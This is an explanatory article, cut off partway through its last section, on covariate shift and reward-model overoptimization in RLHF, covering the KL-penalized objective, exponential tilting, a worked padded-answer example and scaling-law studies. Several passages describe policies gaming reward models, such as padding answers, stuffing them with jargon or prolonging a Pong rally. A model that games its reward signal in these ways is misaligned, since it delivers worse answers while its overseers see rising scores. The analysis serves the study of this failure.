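# Covariate shift between reward-model training data and policy outputs in RLHF

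## How a reward model comes to judge text it was not trained on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They use a reward model because human judgement is slow and expensive. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues scored two million sampled texts in each training run, while their largest set of human judgements numbered about 60,000.

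The reward model is trained on people's comparisons of answers that the language model gave before reinforcement learning began. It then scores the answers that the language model gives during reinforcement learning, which drift further from the earlier ones as training continues. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch covariate shift and have studied it for decades in other settings. RLHF is an awkward case because the reward model's own scores determine where the answers drift.

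### The three stages

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy and write it as $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. A language model builds a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so this probability is a product of token probabilities, and developers can compute it for any response.

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it to imitate good responses written by people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives two reasons for training it further: qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct response to imitate, and people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. The fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$,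 whose responses the raters will compare.

The reward model is trained next, on comparisons in which a rater reads a prompt with two responses and picks one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices among responses from several models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second, longer reply. The label doesn't record whether the rater chose it for the correct name, the advice or the length, so the reward model has to separate these possibilities statistically, over many comparisons.

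To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ as a response to $x$. The score $r(x,y)$ is a single number, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, so developers fix the zero by convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*,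 set it at the average score of the human-written summaries in their data.

The reward model $r_\phi$ is typically a language model whose final layer now outputs one number; $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Developers choose $\phi$ to minimize the loss

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over $D_{\text{ref}}$, the distribution of comparisons between the reference policy's responses. The loss on a comparison is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

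The last stage is reinforcement learning. An algorithm, often one called proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples responses from the current policy, scores them with $r_\phi$, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The aim is to find the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

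where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. If every response the policy gives is $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the divergence is one nat. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs and keeps the outputs from differing too much from those in the reward model's training data.

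### Where the mismatch enters

The function $r_\phi$ appears in both the loss, which averages over responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the objective, which averages over responses from $\pi$. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives the distribution for fitting the reward model as $\rho_{\text{label}}(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ and the distribution for using it as $\rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$. The prompt distributions $\rho_{\text{label}}$ and $\rho$ can differ too, though developers choose their training prompts and could hold them fixed. They can't do this for responses, since the purpose of training is to change the policy's responses.

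When optimization begins, the policy is the reference policy, so its responses have the same distribution as the reward model's training data. Each later update can shift that distribution. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, define the risk of a fitted model as its expected loss under a particular distribution, so a low loss on reference responses doesn't establish a low loss on the updated policy's responses. For example, if the reference policy gives a certain kind of response once in a million times, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons probably contains no instance of it, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score it. Held-out comparisons won't expose errors in that score if they come from the same reference policy.

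*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example. If longer responses are always better in the training data, a reward model may score length itself, and the data don't show where the pattern ends. Once the policy writes answers longer than any in the training data, extra length may not help the reader, but the score keeps rising.

Real datasets are somewhat more varied than one reference policy's output. Stiennon and colleagues drew their summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and several baselines. Tang and colleagues handle this by letting $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stand for a mixture of sources. A broad mixture helps, but it still includes only text that existed when the raters made their judgments.

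Researchers have not settled on a name for the problem. Tang and colleagues call it "reward shift", while the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference in prediction quality between the two distributions. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists "distribution shift" among the central concerns of RLHF. The problem is still a concern in recent work such as *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), which starts from the observation that a fixed reward model's errors get worse as the policy changes.

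### Covariate shift and concept shift

Covariate shift means that the inputs change between training and use while the rule that links inputs to labels stays the same. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, set it apart from concept shift, in which the rule itself changes. (A covariate is a statistician's word for an input variable.)

Whether a change in the data is covariate shift or concept shift depends partly on what one counts as the input. In an example adapted from Kouw and Loog, engineers train a diagnostic system on older patients' blood pressure and then use it on younger patients. If the inputs include age as well as pressure, this is covariate shift, because a given pressure at a given age still means the same thing and only the mix of patients has changed. If pressure is the only input, it is concept shift, because a reading that is normal at seventy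 can be a warning sign at twenty.

In RLHF, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the rater's choice. Covariate shift requires that the preference probability $P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)$ for a given pair of responses stay the same, whichever policy wrote them. This assumption seems fair when the same raters follow the same instructions and don't know where the responses came from. It would fail if developers rewrote the instructions halfway through, or if raters grew stricter as the responses improved. Stiennon and colleagues revised their data collection during their project, so the assumption is probably best treated as an idealization. It also doesn't require the raters to judge well. Raters who are consistently misled by a confident tone still satisfy it, and the harm this causes is separate from the shift.

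When the inputs change but the correct labels don't, a reward model with unlimited comparisons and the capacity to match the raters everywhere would still be accurate, at least on responses that the reference policy sometimes gives. Real reward models have limited data and are very likely misspecified, which means that no setting of their parameters reproduces the raters' choices everywhere. Fitting a misspecified model therefore trades accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others, and the loss favours the responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives most often. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) conclude that even infinitely many comparisons from the reference policy will in general lead to the wrong parameters for a later policy. Collecting more of these comparisons reduces the noise but not this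 error.

### Training that moves its own inputs

In the usual examples of shifted data, something outside the model changes the inputs. Kouw and Loog describe a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner, whose images differ from the software's training images. The software may do badly on the new images, but nobody built the scanner to produce images that the software would get wrong.

Protein design is closer to RLHF. An engineer measures the fitness of some protein sequences (such as how brightly they fluoresce), fits a model to the measurements, and searches for new sequences with high predicted fitness. A sequence's true fitness doesn't depend on the model, so the labelling rule stays fixed. But the new inputs depend on the fitted model, and therefore on the training data, whereas in standard covariate shift the training and test data are independent. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022)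 call this "feedback covariate shift" in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. Under their definition, the training set determines a new distribution of inputs, and a test input is drawn from that distribution and labelled by the original rule. They warn that a model's error on the designed sequences can have an unknown and complicated relationship to its error on the training data.

In RLHF, the comparisons determine the reward model, the reward model steers the policy, and the policy produces the new responses. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and optimization makes both kinds more probable. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the result as an exponential tilting of the reference policy. The ideal solution to the penalized objective multiplies each response's old probability by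 a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Overrated responses therefore become too common among the policy's outputs. Underrated ones become rare, which is also a loss but is harder to notice, since a developer who samples from the policy will seldom see them. The reward model's errors on the new responses should therefore tend to be overestimates, and an average error measured on the old responses does not reveal this.

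RLHF developers have two advantages over protein engineers. They can compute how probable any response is under both policies, and they can pay raters to judge new responses instead of running laboratory experiments.

### A model in place of the rater

Studying the mismatch takes many labels, because people have to judge a policy's responses at many points in every training run to find out whether the responses are still improving. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by replacing the people with a model, called the gold reward model, and treating its score as the truth. It has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that used human comparisons.

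The experiment then copies RLHF. The policy produces pairs of responses, and the gold model labels 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The experimenters hold out a tenth of the pairs for testing and train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They optimize against a small model while tracking the gold score. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so they shift each model's scores to give the initial policy an average of zero. They can then see, at little cost, any growing gap between the two scores, including overoptimization, the stage at which the small model's score climbs while the gold score falls.

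Earlier studies had also used synthetic raters in place of people. Christiano and colleagues ran some of their experiments with a synthetic rater that preferred whichever clip of a video game or simulated robot had earned more of the task's real reward. Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier that rated how positive a text was, and found that 20,000 to 60,000 choices based on its scores were enough to train a policy nearly as well as using the scores directly.

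All these designs assume that the rater is right. The gold model both supplies the labels and scores the results, so the experiment can measure only how badly the small model copies the rater. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because people may choose responses that merely appear to match what they want, and the design cannot detect this. Using a gold model does make the labelling rule a fixed function, so the covariate-shift assumption holds exactly rather than approximately. Gao and colleagues also note that reward models correlate substantially with one another. Their small models and gold model share an architecture and perhaps some blind spots, in which case the experiments would understate how far a reward model can diverge from people's actual judgments.

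### How the concern arose

Researchers were learning rewards from preferences well before they tried it on language models. Christiano and colleagues cite work going back to 2011, most of it on small problems, some with rewards built from hand-coded features. They scaled the approach up to neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots. When the comparisons all came from the start of training, they found that the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to keep a rally going forever instead of scoring.

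A year later, the research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) discussed the problem under the heading "Feedback distribution". It argued that a reward model should be accurate on situations the agent has never visited, both to draw the agent towards good ones and to keep it away from bad ones. It considered the shift more serious for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes rescue a policy as long as the reward model is intact. It offered no principled solution. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues raised the same concern for language models, warning of a "large distributional shift" if the trained policy ends up very different from the one whose samples the raters had labelled.

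Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model tends to be inaccurate away from its training data, "precisely where the policy will learn to go". When new comparisons are collected from the changing policy, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the data and features that it underrates disappear, so raters may never get the chance to correct the mistake.

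The survey sorts problems into "tractable" ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and "fundamental" ones, which would need something other than RLHF. It classes the shift caused by training the reward model and policy together as tractable, but the tendency of reward models to generalize badly, even from correctly labelled data, as fundamental. The two classifications are compatible because developers can always label responses closer to the ones the policy now gives, but the reward model will still have to generalize to the ones it gives next.

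## How optimization moves the policy away from the reward model's data

The penalized objective from the last section has an exact solution, so for a given reward model and penalty strength $\beta$, one can calculate the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion, and which responses would become more common on the way.

### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. The policy that maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

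$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the exponential tilting mentioned earlier, and $Z$ only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. To prove that nothing beats this policy, solve the formula for the score, which gives $r_\phi(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$, and substitute it into the objective. For any policy $\pi$,

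$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r_\phi(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

A response that the reference policy never gives stays at probability zero, however high its score. For the other responses, only differences in score matter, because optimization multiplies the odds of one response against another by $e^{(\text{difference})/\beta}$. Doubling every difference therefore has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

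The formula also shows why the policy drifts toward responses that the reward model overrates. If the reward model overrates a response by $e$ points, that response becomes $\exp(e/\beta)$ times as common, relative to correctly scored ones, as it would be if it were scored correctly. For a one-point error, this factor is 1.6 at $\beta=2$ and 7.4 at $\beta=0.5$. For a four-point error at $\beta=0.5$, it is about 3,000.

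*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar calculation by splitting the score into a true part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds a second tilt, whose size depends on how that part varies among responses of equal quality. In the paper's two-point example, RLHF lowers the share of acceptable responses even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

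### Three types of answer

Suppose the reference policy gives three types of answer to a prompt. 90% are ordinary, with a true reward of 0. 9% are thorough, with a true reward of 1. The remaining 1% are padded, meaning very long and repetitive, with a true reward of −1. The raters judge all of them correctly, but the reward model has learned from the ordinary and thorough answers that length is good, and its data contain too few padded answers to correct this. It scores ordinary answers 0, thorough answers 1 and padded answers 3.

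At $\beta=1$, the tilting formula multiplies the three shares by 1, 2.7 and 20.1. The products are 0.90, 0.245 and 0.201, and dividing each by their sum, 1.35, gives new shares of 67%, 18% and 15%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $\beta$. Its last column shows the percentage of random pairs of answers of different types from each policy that the reward model ranks correctly.

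| $\beta$ | Ordinary | Thorough | Padded | Mean score | True reward | KL (nats) | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 | 89% |
| 2 | 82% | 14% | 4% | 0.26 | 0.095 | 0.04 | 74% |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 15% | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 12% | 72% | 2.28 | −0.60 | 2.84 | 9% |

A little optimization raises the true reward, because the policy starts with nine times as many thorough answers as padded ones. The true reward peaks at about 0.095, near $\beta=2.2$. As $\beta$ falls further, padded answers become more common, and by $\beta=0.5$ they have replaced most of the ordinary answers and some of the thorough ones. The reward model's mean score rises throughout. If the reward model had scored padded answers correctly, at −1, the true reward at $\beta=0.5$ would have been 0.42 instead of −0.60.

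The reward model's scores are the same in every row. Its accuracy falls from 89% to 9% only because the policy gives a different mix of answers. A developer who tested the reward model on held-out comparisons from the reference policy would measure an accuracy close to 89%.

One can also say exactly when the true reward turns. Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$ for the amount of optimization. Differentiating the tilted average gives

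$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_{\text{true}}] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\big(r_{\text{true}},\, r_\phi\big).$$

More optimization helps as long as the better answers among those the policy currently gives tend to score higher. In the example, the covariance between score and quality is 0.05 under the reference policy, zero near $\beta=2.2$, and −0.29 at $\beta=1$. A positive relationship between score and quality in the original data is enough for the first small step to help, but it doesn't guarantee that later steps will.

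### Which errors matter

Padded answers account for a quarter of the mean score at the start and 95% of it at $\beta=0.5$. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the same effect in methods that pick among a model's sampled responses without retraining it. As the weighting shifts towards high scores, a few rare and extreme scores can dominate the choice. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models whose errors lie in different parts of the score range. When the errors are among high-scoring responses, the policy's win rate may look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. Errors among low-scoring responses do much less harm because the tilt makes those responses rarer.

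The tilting formula gives the end point, however, and real training may stop well short of it. RLHF mostly uses policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which learn from responses that the current policy samples, so a rare response has little influence at first. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out what this implies for a simplified policy. In the plainest version every response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, which sets its probability, and this number grows at the rate

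$$\pi(y)\,\big(r_\phi(y) - \text{average score}\big).$$

In the example, the initial rate is 0.01 × 2.88, or about 0.03, for padded answers and 0.09 × 0.88, or about 0.08, for thorough answers. Thorough answers therefore gain faster at first, although padded answers have the higher score. A developer who stopped early might never see the padded answers become a problem.

Shang and colleagues prove a more general version. If the reward model errs only on responses that are improbable enough at the start, training on its scores gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward, up to some chosen time. But the probability threshold shrinks exponentially as that time gets longer. They also show that underrating a common, mediocre response can be useful, because a policy trained on correct scores may settle on it for a long time before finding something better.

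These proofs cover a single prompt and exact gradients, and the result about mediocre responses treats each response as unrelated to the others. In a real language model, an update that makes thorough answers more likely may well make other long answers more likely too. The general form of the equation includes a term for this spillover, which is large when two responses have similar internal features. So the low starting probability of padded answers probably gives less protection in practice than the simplest version of the result suggests.

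### Gao and colleagues' curves

The example has one error of a known size. For real reward models, the point at which the true reward starts to fall has to be measured, and Gao and colleagues did this in 2022 using the gold reward model described earlier. They optimized against smaller reward models trained on the gold model's labels, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-$n$ sampling changes the distribution of responses without any training, by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats for $n=1{,}000$.

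They plotted the gold score against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and found that two simple curves fit well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. They are $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the paper, but $\beta$ already stands for the penalty here. The $a$ term is a steady gain, and the $b$ term is a loss that eventually overtakes it. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $\log d = a/b - 1$ for reinforcement learning.

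Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then found that it still held at $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. Their reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at $d=0$, and they note that it probably fails there.

Larger reward models did better. For reinforcement learning, this was almost entirely because the loss term $b$ shrank smoothly with size, while $a$ stayed about the same. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the reward-model score and the gold score was also nearly the same for both policies.

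KL divergence was a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to reach the same gold score, perhaps because training also changes the policy in ways unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the reward model's score instead of KL divergence.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once only lowered the validation loss from 0.686 to 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the coefficients didn't follow a simple formula.

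### Noise and extrapolation

A reward model's score can outrun the gold score for two quite different reasons. The first is noise. Suppose that the score equals the gold reward plus an independent random error, with both normally distributed around zero. Picking responses with high scores then picks out good responses and lucky ones alike, and the expected gold reward at a given score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

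If the two variances are equal, the gold reward rises half as much as the score. Because the gold reward still rises whenever the score does, this kind of noise can't make it peak and then fall.

Gao and colleagues did observe a fall in the gold score, so there had to be another cause. They explain that the policy leaves the region where the reward model's score tracks the gold score, for example by producing answers longer than any in the training data. They attribute the $b$ term mostly to this, and the gap between the two scores' initial slopes to noise. This seems reasonable, but it is an interpretation of two fitted numbers, and they acknowledge that errors with a less well-behaved distribution could also break the monotonic pattern.

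The choice of remedy depends on whether the reward model's error comes from misspecification or noise. The covariate-shift account applies to misspecification, and Ackermann and colleagues explicitly interpret overoptimization this way. When a misspecified reward model is fitted to the first policy's responses, the policy gradient is generally wrong after the first update, so even unlimited reinforcement learning may not reach the best policy. Noise is present even when the responses come from the same distribution as the training data.

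### How much improvement a dataset can support

The missing formula for the amount of data came in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the furthest that developers let the policy move from the reference policy. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

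Their theory treats alignment as a selection problem. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool admissible as answers. The comparisons cover $M$ pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and the reference policy also picks its responses without regard to reward. Under these assumptions, no method can gain more than

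$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

A standard inequality in information theory gives the limit from $K$. Rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed, so moving the policy by $K$ nats can raise the average reward by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. The bound is tightest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This matches the 2022 experiments, where gold scores rose roughly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ before falling.

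The number of comparisons, $M$, limits the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is just the average. Only about $2pM$ of the compared responses are admissible for a given prompt. The best possible choice is the best of these, and the best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Comparisons therefore have steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the gain would require raising the number of admissible responses to its fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000.

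Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this ceiling. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which uses all $M$ comparisons and gives a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random group of up to $e^K$ admissible responses from this list and returns the highest-ranked one. Choosing the best of $s$ responses adds at most $\log s$ nats of KL divergence, so the policy stays within the limit $K$. Because $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the gain falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$ when $K$ and the number of relevant comparisons are large. When labels are noisy, they rank each response by the fraction of comparisons it wins, and the loss from misrankings goes to zero as the list grows.

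The practical advice is to increase the budget $K$ in step with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization. But the theory doesn't itself predict the fall in gold reward, because the proof uses an ideal reward model that scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. On average, these scores are no higher than the gold reward the policy achieves, so a bigger budget can't hurt. The law describes how high the peak can be, while the fall beyond it comes from reward models worse than the ideal.

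### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts from a fixed 4-billion-parameter model, giving 300 pairs per prompt, and increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. To test each reward model, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-$n$ at many values of $n$, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

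This peak grew very slowly with the data. Over the whole range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ goes only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation among ten trained models, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which was not a statistically significant difference from $\sqrt{\log M}$. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better than $\log M$ for the two larger reward models. The experiments are therefore strong evidence of logarithmic growth and weaker evidence for the square root.

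The pattern held when the researchers added label noise by drawing labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model. This changed 33.6% of the labels, but the $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. The pattern also held when they reweighted all 8,192 responses by the exponential of their scores, which approximates the tilted policy, instead of picking the best of $n$. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) The gold rewards weren't quite normally distributed, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions are somewhat violated.

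All of these responses came from a fixed policy, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work. This is a serious limitation because reweighting 8,192 samples can't produce a response that isn't among them, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually make a one-in-a-million response common. The experiments therefore probably capture early drift much better than later drift.

### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

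If the covariate-shift account is right, a fixed reward model should tend to become less accurate on the policy's outputs as training proceeds. Few studies measure this directly. Most report average scores over training, which can show that something went wrong but not how many responses the reward model misjudged.

There is good evidence that a reward model's accuracy depends on which model wrote the responses it ranks. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on responses from other language models and another on responses from their own initial policy, using a gold model to label both sets. The first reward model correctly ranked 76% of pairs from the other models but only 59% of pairs from the policy. Some of this gap exists because the policy's pairs were harder to rank, since even the reward model trained on the policy's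 responses ranked only 66% of them correctly. Training on the policy's responses therefore improved accuracy on them by about seven points. These accuracies were measured before reinforcement learning began, so they don't show how accuracy would change later.

Average proxy and gold scores often diverge during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies policies trained on rubric scores, which measure how well a response meets a list of criteria. On a medical task, the rubric and gold scores rose together until about step 240. The gold score then fell from its peak of 31%, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%.

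Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found similar declines in creative writing. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and write a verdict, and a larger judge of the same family serves as the gold model. In one run, the policy's gold Elo rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501. They didn't rely on their reconstruction of how often the reward model and the gold model agreed on individual pairs during training, because their records didn't reliably identify the responses.

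Two other studies tracked a fixed reward on the policy's own samples and found no decline in its reliability. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on questions with known answers, using a judge's probability estimates as the reward. Over 100 steps and 25,600 samples per run, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) applied a frozen scoring model to responses from across 310 training steps. In the runs that remained stable, it found no significant trend in how often a correct response outscored an incorrect one.

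These results suggest that accuracy doesn't have to fall whenever the policy changes. Both studies used problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics, where a judge may be able to recognize a correct solution whatever its style. Open-ended writing gives a policy many more ways to raise its score without improving. Both runs were fairly short, though step counts aren't comparable between experiments.

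Drift isn't always the reason a reward is nearly unrelated to correctness. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model lost 43 percentage points of accuracy during training while its answers grew longer and filled up with citations and legal jargon. The correlation between reward and correctness stayed near zero throughout, so the reward seems to have been a poor measure of correctness from the beginning, and correcting for changes in the policy would not have fixed it.

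### What benchmark scores predict

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of responses with known rankings. The three-answer example gives a reason to doubt this method, since a reward model that starts at 89% can still ruin the policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's performance, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies that performed quite differently.

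Later work has mostly confirmed this. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They tested several versions of accuracy, including one that ignores errors on responses scored too low for the policy to shift toward them. This version usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

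Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories at every size, but training with the immediate judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. Training with an earlier version of one reasoning judge, which had 79.2% accuracy, also produced a better policy than training with a later version that had 82.3%.

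This reversal could be an effect of distribution shift, but the experiment can't establish that, because the two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods. The gold model was also an immediate judge, so it may have favored the same kinds of output as the other immediate judges. When a different model compared outputs from two of the settings, it preferred those from policies trained with immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the highly rated stories opened with the same line.

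The weak correlations also have a cause other than distribution shift. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. Accuracy depends only on how the responses are ranked, while the policy gradient also depends on how far apart their scores are. In their experiment, the variance of the scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one pass through the training prompts, while accuracy on the policy's outputs had a correlation of −0.28. The −0.28 shouldn't be taken as typical, because the handful of reward models included one deliberately built to be perfectly accurate but give nearly equal scores. With longer training, policies trained with the less accurate reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

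Benchmarks predict best-of-$n$ results much better than PPO results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models by using each to choose among 16 responses from a fixed policy, and benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. The benchmark could identify poor reward models, but all the decent ones led to similar performance. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, so the results would not show any later collapse.

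Performance was similar with one large exception. Some reward models with high benchmark scores gave poor results when they were built from a different starting model than the policy, even if both starting models descended from the same base model, or when their training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model and prompts instead of downloading the finished reward model.

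## What the density ratio says about reward-model error

If we know how much more often a later policy gives each response than the reference policy does, we can use a reward model's error on the reference policy's responses to bound, though not determine, its error on the later policy's responses. Tang and colleagues give a short derivation of this bound that works for any reward model.

### Moving the average from one policy to another

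Let $e(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - r_{\text{true}}(x,y)$ be the reward model's error on response $y$ to prompt $x$. The average of $e$ over the current policy's responses is how much the reward model overstates the policy's quality. It is also the gap between the objective that training maximizes and the one developers want to maximize, since both contain the same KL penalty.

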